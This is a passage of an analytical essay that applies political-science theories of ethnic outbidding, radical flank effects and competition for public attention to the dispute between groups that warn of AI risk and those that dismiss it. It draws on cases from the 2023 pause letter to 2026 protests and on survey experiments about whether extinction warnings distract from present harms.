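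Mitchell and colleagues' explanation is that voters wanted a tough representative inside a settlement they increasingly accepted. In 2003, large proportions of SDLP and Ulster Unionist supporters thought the rival party in their own bloc stood up better for their community. People can want a tough negotiator without wanting the negotiations to fail. Mitchell and colleagues call the winners "ethnic tribune" parties, meaning they are firm about identity but pragmatic about sharing money and other resources.

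Party manifestos changed in the same direction. In 1998 nearly three-quarters of the classifiable sentences in the DUP's manifesto expressed unionist views, but by 2016 fewer than a tenth did. The gap between the two main unionist parties on this measure had closed by 2011. The nationalist parties also converged, though less completely. These figures measure how much a party wrote about the constitutional question, so a fall could mean that the party changed its views or only that it stopped raising the subject.

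Voters' choices suggest that the change among unionists went beyond emphasis. In 1998, Protestants with strongly unionist views were twice as likely to give their first preference to the DUP as to the Ulster Unionists, while those with weaker views favoured the Ulster Unionists by a similar margin. By 2016, the strength of these views hardly affected the choice between the two parties. Among Catholics, however, strength of nationalism still separated Sinn Féin voters from SDLP voters.

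Traditional Unionist Voice, a conventional outbidder, split from the DUP in 2007 and took a harder line. Although there was an opening for a harder-line party, it won only 2.5 per cent of first preferences in 2011, 3.4 per cent in 2016 and 2.6 per cent in 2017.

The SDLP, which had been moderate all along, gained little from any of this. *Does Moderation Pay in a Consociational Democracy?*, a study based on interviews with leading figures, describes it as the electoral loser. The study attributes Sinn Féin's success to presenting itself as the stronger nationalist voice while softening its message and helping to run the institutions. Power-sharing rewarded a tough reputation combined with new pragmatism, which the SDLP could not offer.

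A victory for the harder-line party is therefore poor evidence of outbidding unless that party or its rival has also hardened its position. It is less certain that power-sharing caused the moderation, because Northern Ireland moved from armed conflict to peace in the same period, and peace could have softened opinion under any rules for choosing ministers.

### Inequality and federalism

Economic conditions may also affect what a radical party can gain. *Turning discontent into votes* (McGauvran and Stewart, 2021) covers 124 ethnic parties in 22 European countries. It uses expert surveys from 2011 and 2017 to compare changes in the parties' positions with changes in income inequality between ethnic groups. Most parties became more extreme on ethnic questions where inequality rose and more moderate where it fell.

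They then examined more than 600 candidates in mayoral elections in Romania and Slovakia, mainly from Hungarian minority parties. Every candidate faced at least one rival from another party of the same minority. Candidates from more extreme parties did better where inequality between groups was high. Inequality can align voters' economic grievances with their ethnic ones, which gives them less reason to weigh one against the other.

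This evidence concerns extremism, which can arise without outbidding. For example, a party may harden its demands in response to supporters who have fallen behind economically. McGauvran and Stewart acknowledge that outbidding is hard to observe because party leaders decide on it in private.

Federalism, which gives regions their own elected governments, could either discourage or encourage outbidding. Zuber expects national politics to become calmer when regions decide the most divisive questions. But in a region where a national minority forms the majority, the minority's parties no longer need to unite to win representation, so they can compete with one another more freely.

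That rivalry need not be radical, because parties running a region also need policies on the economy and public services. In Catalonia, parties hardened their demands for independence but addressed them to people living in the region, whatever their descent. Zuber also expects moderation where regions have real influence over national policy, since regional parties can then point to gains from cooperation. Researchers still lack data on enough parties over enough years to test these predictions.

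### A checklist of conditions

Five conditions that favor outbidding come from the study of ethnic politics, and an observer can look for them in other disputes, including those over AI. The evidence is broadest for the single dimension and most mixed for the closed audience. No study has tested all five together. Finding them in a dispute makes outbidding more plausible but does not prove it.

| Condition | What to look for | Evidence from ethnic parties |
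|---|---|---|
| A closed audience | Supporters who would not consider anyone from the other side | Present in Ceylon; mixed results across Europe |
| A single dimension | One issue that outweighs all others, or several that divide people the same way | Ceylon in 1956 but not 1965; India; European parties' ratings |
| Rivals on the same side | Competitors for the same supporters, able to accuse each other of betrayal | Decisive in Ceylon; a hard-line challenger failed in Northern Ireland |
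| Cheap promises | Claims that cost the bidder little, because others will pay or nobody will check | Ceylon's language law |
| No reward for sharing power | Competitors who gain nothing by working with opponents | Northern Ireland had such a reward, and its hard-line parties moderated |

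## Applying the theory to groups that win no seats

Most groups that argue about AI risk will never run for office. A theory of party competition can still apply to them if they compete for something scarce that the same people can give or withhold, if more extreme claims win more of it, and if the groups respond to one another.

### What replaces votes, threats and office

| In party theory | For groups that win no seats | What an observer would have to find |
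|---|---|---|
| Votes | Attention, donations, members, or access to officials and companies | A group gaining support at a rival's expense after a harder claim |
| Blackmail potential | The power to shame an ally, or to withdraw money or labour from it | An ally that changed course because of the threat |
| Exclusion from office | Never having to carry out the policy | Demands that grow because nobody will test them |

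Donations are the closest equivalent to votes, because a donor cannot give the same dollar to two groups. Donations can also determine whether a group survives. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* is a post about the finances of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. A commenter on the post asked how the group would tell its volunteers that it had money only until October.

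The other substitutes behave less like votes. A group can get attention from its opponents as well as its supporters, and a claim that wins attention may lose the group its access to officials. Because a campaign group has no common unit for its gains and losses, as a party has in votes, an observer has to say which resource the speaker was after.

Warning of human extinction, the largest claim, may also be a poor way to win members. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. In March 2026, participants read about various harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization* similarly reports that, among 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and children had the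 most potential to mobilise people.

Stated willingness to take part only imperfectly predicts who turns up. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI's largest protest by February 2026 drew about 300 people, and that a rally on 21 November drew around 1,000. But AI changed a great deal between those dates, so the growth is weak evidence that stronger claims attract members.

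Blackmail potential has a clearer parallel in the 2018 employee revolt at Google against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) includes the revolt in its catalogue of protests. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition and several resigned. Google then announced that it would let the contract expire, and it published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. The protesters could embarrass the company and withdraw their labour, even though they did not run it.

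Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government, bars the companies from halting services in response to boycott pressure. This is a further obstacle for protesters, because threatening the companies is less useful when they have agreed not to give in.

Campaign groups, at least, also closely resemble parties excluded from office. The activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike to demand that Anthropic pause its work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. If the company had agreed, its managers would have had to work out how to pause and what to do if competitors carried on. Companies have to deliver their own products, but when a company predicts that a bill would ruin the industry and the bill fails, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

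### Parties as coalitions of groups

Much of this adaptation may be unnecessary for groups that work inside a party. In *A Theory of Political Parties*, Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2012) argue that American parties are coalitions of interest groups and activists ("policy demanders") that agree on a programme and then nominate politicians committed to it.

In the imaginary country used to illustrate the theory, shepherds want a tariff on wool, teachers want new schools, clergy want to ban alcohol, and coffee growers want a four-lane highway. Each group could run its own candidate, but they do better by sharing one. The coffee growers settle for two lanes, partly because the tax needed for four would draw the attention of voters who normally ignore politics. Later, a president from a rival coalition neglects the groups that chose him and wins re-election anyway. His party's groups then insist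 on nominees with proven loyalty.

Nominations matter because lobbying officeholders works reliably only for policies they favour. A group can see how a legislator votes, but it cannot easily see whether they worked behind the scenes to pass a bill. Before a nomination, several candidates need money and volunteers, and few voters are watching. A group can therefore ask for commitments then, and rival groups can ask for larger ones.

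Voters limit these demands less than Downs's model suggests. Bawn and colleagues describe an "electoral blind spot", a range of positions that voters treat as equivalent because they do not notice the differences. In a survey of people who voted in the 2000 presidential election, only 62 per cent knew that George W. Bush was more conservative than Al Gore, after a correction for guessing. Only 47 per cent knew which party had controlled the House of Representatives. A party can nominate a candidate at the edge of the blind spot without losing votes, but it will lose if it goes further and its opponent does not.

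For AI, the size of the blind spot probably depends on the issue. Few voters could compare two proposals for testing advanced models, so a party has room to adopt what its allied groups want. Data centres are easier for voters to see, and Gage cites an exit poll from the 2026 midterms in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

The theory also gives groups a reason to limit their demands, which Bawn and colleagues take from an older model of legislatures. Three legislators each propose a bill worth 3 to their own district and −1 to each of the others. If each votes only for their own bill, every bill fails and everyone gets 0. If two of them vote for each other's bills and against the third, each gets 3 − 1 = 2, and the third legislator gets −2. A member who keeps demanding more may lose an alliance that benefits them. Outbidding is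 therefore more likely among groups trying to enter a party's coalition than among its settled members.

Bawn and colleagues admit that nominations are hard to study and that decisive tests of their theory are hard to find. They add an explanation of how competition between groups can change a party's position even if most voters' views have not changed.

### Limited room for public problems

Commentators and many campaigners seek attention without trying to nominate anyone. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. News outlets, legislatures and other "public arenas" can each deal with only so many problems at once, a limit the paper calls carrying capacity. Success in one arena helps a problem enter others, but it needs sustained drama to stay there.

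Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a later summary of the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems become famous, professionals and activists sustain a larger number, and most remain at the margins. Campaigners against deepfakes and campaigners against extinction can therefore be rivals even if they agree about every fact, because a newspaper or a committee may have room for only one of their issues.

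The internet has loosened this limit but not removed it. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* applied the model to blogs and found that they gave outsiders more opportunities to raise problems. But only a few blogs became recognised arenas, and their writers still had to compete for coverage in the mainstream media.

In the model, escalation can also happen without outbidding. A warning loses its drama when people have heard it before, so a campaigner may make the next one stronger even if no rival has said anything.

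### Proving commitment

In *The Strategies of Terrorism*, Kydd and Walter argue that armed groups may outbid each other when they compete to lead the same side and the public cannot tell the "zealots" from the "sellouts" who will concede too much. The public may want a tough negotiator, as many voters in Northern Ireland did. It may also choose a leader more extreme than itself because it expects the income and power of office to soften anyone. A group can prove its commitment by making a sacrifice.

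The comparison with AI campaigns concerns only this signalling. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the great majority of AI activists condemn violence. PauseAI does not let its members break the law. But AI activists are familiar with the suspicion of selling out. Many advocates have taken what Transformer calls an "inside game" approach, working for AI companies, governments or think tanks. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US complained to Transformer that some of them still regard certain AI companies as "good guys", although all the leading companies are in the same race.

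One split resembles the emergence of a harder-line rival. According to PauseAI, the founders of Stop AI left PauseAI because its leadership would not allow illegal direct action. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police later arrested three Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and that the group has been extremely adversarial towards the rest of the AI safety field. Even if PauseAI's account of its rival is accurate, the founders may have left because they thought legal protest was too weak, not to win over PauseAI's supporters.

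Protest that requires serious personal sacrifice also remains unusual. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2 December 2026) describes the tenth day of a hunger strike by 22-year-old Elliot Callender outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Pho observed a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. If advocates were competing intensely to prove their commitment, more of them would probably be taking such measures.

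The evidence on competition is mixed even for armed groups. Conrad and Greene found that greater competition led to more severe attacks, but the study of Hamas and Fatah found that it could also discourage violence.

### When radicals help moderates

Outbidding theory predicts that a hard-line group will take supporters from a moderate one or force it to harden its position. But researchers who study social movements have often found that radicals leave moderates better off. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines the term as the benefit or damage that radical groups' actions bring to moderates' reputation and effectiveness. Outside audiences decide who counts as radical by judging whether a group's aims, language and tactics are legitimate.

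Haines began with the American civil rights movement, in a 1984 article and a 1988 book. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, explains that in the book Haines measured the effect by how much money civil rights organisations received from outside sources, including churches, unions, foundations and government. Haines disputed the popular belief that Black radicals had done the movement more harm than good. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) report the argument that the rise of Black Power and the urban riots increased funding for moderates. They also cite a study of the Texas women's movement, in which moderates got political elites to listen to them by publicly distancing themselves from radicals.

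Cause and effect are hard to separate in historical cases. Radicals may turn to drastic tactics because moderates are already gaining support, and it would then look as if the radicals had caused the gain. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) therefore ran two online experiments for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total.

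Participants first read about one group in the movement. The researchers randomly varied whether the group had moderate or radical demands and, separately, whether it used moderate or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, and the radical ones were damaging company property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

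| Average rating of the moderate group | After reading about moderate tactics | After reading about radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Identification, animal rights | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Support, climate | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Identification, climate | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Willingness to act, climate | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The experiments used different scales, so the rows are not comparable. In both experiments, support for the moderate group rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. The researchers attribute this to contrast. A group that holds peaceful demonstrations seems less radical next to one that throws stones, and people identify with the peaceful group more.

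Radical demands made no significant difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment, and they greatly reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for that group was 4.46 when its demands were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical. Radical tactics reduced its support less, from 3.94 to 2.99. This evidence suggests that a group that outbid its rivals by demanding more would lose support among the general public. It might still gain support among committed activists, whom the experiments did not study separately.

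Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast effect because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Over a longer period, participants might have blended the groups and thought worse of both. The experiments also did not include opponents trying to persuade participants that the moderates and radicals were the same people.

Other results are broadly compatible but less uniform. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed invented newspaper articles to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. A radical flank increased support for moderates in the British experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the American one. Climate Emergency Fund's *Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polls taken before and after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022, which found that support for the more moderate Friends of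 the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent. The fund finances climate protest, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

Extreme protest may damage the cause itself. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article describes six experiments, on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. But Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for climate policies or for animal rights more generally.

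No published study appears to have tested radical flank effects in AI protest. Social Change Lab wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that "virtually no empirical research exists" on mobilising people around AI governance. Advocates therefore argue by analogy with other movements. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades had drawn attention to home insulation and helped moderate groups win policy changes, but that violence could tarnish a whole movement. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that protest will lead people to associate reasonable AI safety organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

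A study of AI could survey opinion of PauseAI before and after an action by Stop AI. If PauseAI gained support without changing its demands, that would be a radical flank effect. If it lost supporters to Stop AI and then hardened its demands to recover them, that would be outbidding.

### AI groups and the conditions for outbidding

AI groups have rivals on their own side, which is the condition they meet most clearly of the five drawn from ethnic politics. PauseAI and Stop AI seek activists with similar fears, and AI safety and AI ethics researchers compete for money and attention. Easy promises are also common, since most campaigners will not have to carry out what they demand.

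A closed audience is much rarer. A voter usually has one vote in each contest, but a supporter of AI regulation can follow, join and give to several groups. Two groups seeking the same 100 sympathisers must divide them if each person may join only one, but each group can have all 100 if people may join both. Mills reports that two weeks after PauseAI's November rally, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug UK led hundreds of people through London to demand controls on AI. The same person could have attended both events. Money and spare time are still limited, so the comparison with votes works best for large donors and full-time activists.

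People also disagree about AI along more than one dimension, a point *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) makes in its title. Groups with different priorities can outbid each other only when their audience cares about a single issue, as voters in a local referendum on a data centre might.

The reward for cooperation depends on who is in power. Transformer credits insiders with results such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The Trump administration rescinded the order, which weakened the case for working quietly with officials in Washington. A common goal would also give groups a reason to cooperate, but Rogers doubted that the various critics of AI could agree on one.

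Companies fit the theory less well than campaign groups. An AI company that exaggerates the danger of its products may frighten customers, and one that exaggerates their safety may have to defend the claim in court. Google's employees could also punish their company for a decision they opposed. These pressures restrain a company much as the prospect of office restrains a party, although they apply more to its claims about its products than to its forecasts about regulation.

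*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that AI companies have fuelled much of the public panic about AI, and that fear and confusion benefit them by diverting attention from present harms and strengthening their influence over regulation. But a company may gain from fear without having spread it for that purpose, and many participants in the debate plainly mean what they say. A person who goes on hunger strike for ten days is probably sincere, though the strike alone doesn't show whether they also want to outdo a rival.

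### Whether the six factions form polarised pluralism

Sartori's rules for deciding which parties count would shorten Gage's list of six camps, even though the camps at first resemble the fragmented party systems Sartori described. In Gage's account, the AI Ethics camp has influence but no political spending, and the Pragmatists work only on the text of bills. Either could still count if a majority needed its help to pass a law or if it could make an ally change course, but one cannot tell this from the number of camps alone.

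Also, no faction holds the centre as the Christian Democrats did in Italy. In the United States, the White House has sided with the technology investors, at one end of the dispute over regulation. The investors' populist opponents on the left and right can combine. In the 2026 midterms, voters in ten states opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Gage finds that both populist camps oppose the investors on this issue. A comparable alliance in Italy would have joined the Communists with the neo-fascists.

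The resemblance is therefore superficial. The factions do not run for election under their own names, and they depend on two parties that alternate in office. AI safety advocates had allies in the White House under Biden and lost much of that influence under Trump, whereas Italy's Communists had no comparable turn in power.

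## Competition for attention between amplifiers and dismissers

Amplifiers and dismissers of AI risk compete mostly through what they publish, so the dates of their statements help to show who was answering whom. The exchange that shaped the present debate began in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

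The letter seems to have been a response to new evidence more than to a rival. It cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 to support its claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and it named no competing campaign. It is harder to tell whether the replies to the letter were responses to evidence or to a rival.

### Two replies in one week

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been working on the subject since 2001, refused to sign the letter because, Business Insider reported, he thought it played down the danger and proposed "too little to solve it". Time magazine published his alternative, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), on 29 March. In it, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

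Yudkowsky's direct response to the letter is the nearest thing to a classic outbid in the whole exchange. He demanded far more than the letter did and appealed to many of the same readers. But he had been trying for some twenty years to make the industry take the danger seriously, so his belief in it was not a response to anyone. He said he was speaking so plainly because friends had told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard of the risk, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build such systems. The letter probably determined when he published, but his long-standing estimate of the danger is enough to explain how much he asked for.

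Two days later, researchers who study present harms criticized the letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which the letter cited first among its sources. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" and said the letter addressed none of the harms that AI was already causing. That claim was too strong, because they agreed with the letter's proposal to watermark synthetic media and included synthetic media in their own list of harms.

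Gebru and colleagues also wrote that they were dismayed by the positive press coverage of the letter, which is direct evidence of rivalry for attention. This looks like static bidding, because there is little sign that they raised their own demands to compete. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and to answer for what their products do, and they had already proposed some of the letter's remedies in 2021.

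### The extinction statement and Andreessen's answer

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, although they ran two of the companies that signatories of the March letter had asked to stop. The statement described the harm more starkly than the letter had, but contained almost no demands. This is closer to centripetal competition than to outbidding, because the organisers sought broader support by giving up a contentious demand, and gained signatories who would have rejected it.

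Marc Andreessen answered a week later with an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which mocked the idea of software that would "spring to life and decide to murder the human race". He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). So he was responding to his opponents' success with an audience he also wanted, not to a new finding about AI safety.

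Andreessen's essay also divides supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. The names come from the American prohibition of alcohol, which suited both preachers and smugglers. In a passage that SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted, he argued that the bootleggers usually win because they get rules that protect them from competition. Andreessen had a financial interest too, since his firm invests in AI companies and stood to lose from regulation. That is a reason to check his claims, but it does not refute them.

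In June 2023, Marc Andreessen called the development of AI a moral obligation. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that these deaths were a form of murder. He took this harder position within months, while governments were paying more attention to his opponents. This may be a case of outbidding by a dismisser. He may also have only been following his June argument to its conclusion, since anyone who expects AI to save lives will think that some people will die if it is delayed.

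### The book and the superintelligence statement

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book repeated the claim in Yudkowsky's 2023 article, in which he wrote that "everyone will die" if development went ahead. The warning reached more readers in 2025 but was no stronger, so the book is another case of static bidding.

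In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and strong public support for it. In 2023 the institute had wanted a six-month pause. The new demand had no end date, but it covered a narrower class of systems.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that one aim was to expose a division. People who wanted to build superintelligence and people who wanted to prevent it had both signed the 2023 extinction statement, so he wanted a text that only opponents would sign. He invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. This fits the idea of outbidding well, because the institute hardened its demand partly to distinguish itself from others who claim to stand for safety. But AI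 had also advanced a great deal in the two and a half years since the 2023 statement, and nobody outside the institute can tell how much each reason mattered.

The Future of Life Institute lists 31,810 signatures for the letter and 134,015 for the 2025 statement. AI was far better known by 2025, and signing takes almost no effort, so the larger count does not show that the harder demand won more support. The institute's next declaration, in March 2026, was about machines replacing people and power collecting in unaccountable institutions, concerns that a much wider coalition shares. This choice of subjects suggests that the institute was not committed to making ever larger claims.

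Critics in 2025 mostly repeated the reply critics had given in 2023. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) called the extinction thesis an ideological distraction from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He was responding directly to the book and to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. He made almost the same charge as Gebru and colleagues had, but also pointed to a speculative bubble in AI investment.

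| Statement | Stronger than the speaker's earlier position? | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Unclear | GPT-4 |
| Yudkowsky's article, March 2023 | In its public demand, perhaps; not in its belief | The letter, and encouraging reactions from outsiders |
| Reply by Gebru and colleagues, March 2023 | Little sign of it | The letter and its press coverage |
| Andreessen's essay and manifesto, June and October 2023 | Yes, between the two | Opponents' success in Washington |
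| Book by Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | No | A wider audience for an old claim |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Yes, in duration | A rival camp, and more capable AI |

### Rivalry within the safety movement

Tegmark calls the two sides of this division Camp A and Camp B. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, so its own company or country should build it first and safely. Camp B does not want anyone to race. Tegmark says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for new medicines. He belongs to Camp B, so his description of Camp A comes from an opponent.

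The division may also be less sharp than he suggests. A user of a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with limited resources, many of whom work on AI safety) polled its readers and received 39 replies. Thirteen per cent opposed ever building artificial general intelligence, 26 per cent wanted some kind of immediate pause, and 21 per cent wanted a pause if AI crossed a particular threshold. Another 31 per cent preferred other regulation, and 5 per cent wanted to speed up development in a safe American laboratory. Most of the answers fell somewhere between the camps, though the sample was tiny and self-selected, and a critic pointed out that it included none of the movement's large donors.

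Members of the same forum had argued over tactics as soon as Yudkowsky's article appeared. One feared it would alienate people who were sympathetic to safety research but wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another called the airstrike proposal insane for anyone who, like most experts, put the chance of catastrophe below 20 per cent. Its defenders replied that extreme demands can make moderate ones look reasonable (the radical flank effect), and that a person who expects extinction ought to say what preventing it would take. One reader showed the article to four friends outside the movement. Two thought a slowdown or new safeguards made sense, although one of those two found the article overwrought.

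By 2026 the quarrel had moved to whether to campaign on extinction at all. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of Humans First argues that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring people to protests, but that talk of extinction among wealthy technologists will not. Anton Leicht fears that a movement that takes up everyone's grievances will drop the one that brought it together. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer psychological reasons to think McCoy is right about what draws crowds: people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine and don't see their own lives in a story about the end of humanity.

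If they are right, campaigners competing for a mass audience have a reason to talk about smaller and nearer harms. The pressure to make larger claims would then be strongest among people who are already convinced.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public chat server.

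PauseAI condemned the attack, along with violence and harassment of any kind, and so did others in AI safety. The approval that Transformer found came mostly from social media users outside the field, some of whom asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail.

One alleged attacker is not enough evidence that warnings about extinction cause violence, because very many people have heard those warnings and the account of this man's motives rests on early reports. This does not mean that such language is harmless. The Center for AI Safety had earlier hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as director of public engagement. Podcast recordings then surfaced in which he called burning down the AI laboratories the "proper reaction". The center parted ways with him little more than two weeks after hiring him, and he said he regretted the words.

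In the armed conflicts that Kydd and Walter studied, groups could win followers by proving they would go further than their rivals. The main AI safety organisations have responded to violence, and to talk of violence, by distancing themselves from it.

### The distraction argument

Like ethics researchers, the scientific journal Nature has argued that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. Its editors made this argument in a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

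In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. Airlines run about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 12 million flights. Price rounded this to one in 10 million and treated it as the highest acceptable probability for a risk to the whole species. On this view, those who want to set the risk aside bear the burden of proof, and the editors had not met it.

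The principle is sound, but it answers only part of the editorial. It shows that somebody should be studying extinction, but not how a newspaper or a legislature should divide its time between extinction and, say, biased hiring software.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms as a formal argument. Its main premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not yet exist. A further premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

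They find the main premise poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth, and it would also explain the growing worry about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Many academics and politicians with no stake in an AI company signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute. The demand for causal evidence is still fair, and it applies equally to people who say that no distraction occurs.

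### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes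 were within ten years and how much each would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

The table gives the change in ratings among people who had read about extinction. If the distraction argument were right about public opinion, the figures for immediate harms should be negative.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
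| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so the table shows significance after correcting for the number of tests. The only result that supports the distraction argument comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold after correction (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential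 ones, whatever they had read.

So a handful of alarming headlines does not seem to make people care less about present harms. Some amplifiers have claimed more than this. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, reported that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". But participants could rate every risk on the list highly, whereas an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the experiments do not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

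Evidence on those questions is thin. A forum post, *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, gathered the evidence available in 2023. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, even though the risk of extinction from AI had been in the news for months. However, three of the four round tables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November concerned subjects related to extinction.

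Funding for work on present harms had also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $0.57 million over five years in 2021. The evidence from internet searches was mixed. In a simple statistical model, more interest in extinction was associated with more searches for the League and fewer for AI and copyright, by about 0.3 standard deviations each. The post's author, who works in AI governance and leans towards the extinction camp, calls each piece of evidence weak. Foundations can also take more than a year to change course, so grants made in 2023 could not have been conclusive evidence.

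### Which statements people agree with

If strong claims won the public over, amplifiers and dismissers would both have reason to keep strengthening theirs. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) provides some evidence on whether strong claims do this. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and showed them five quotations about AI in random order, without the speakers' names.

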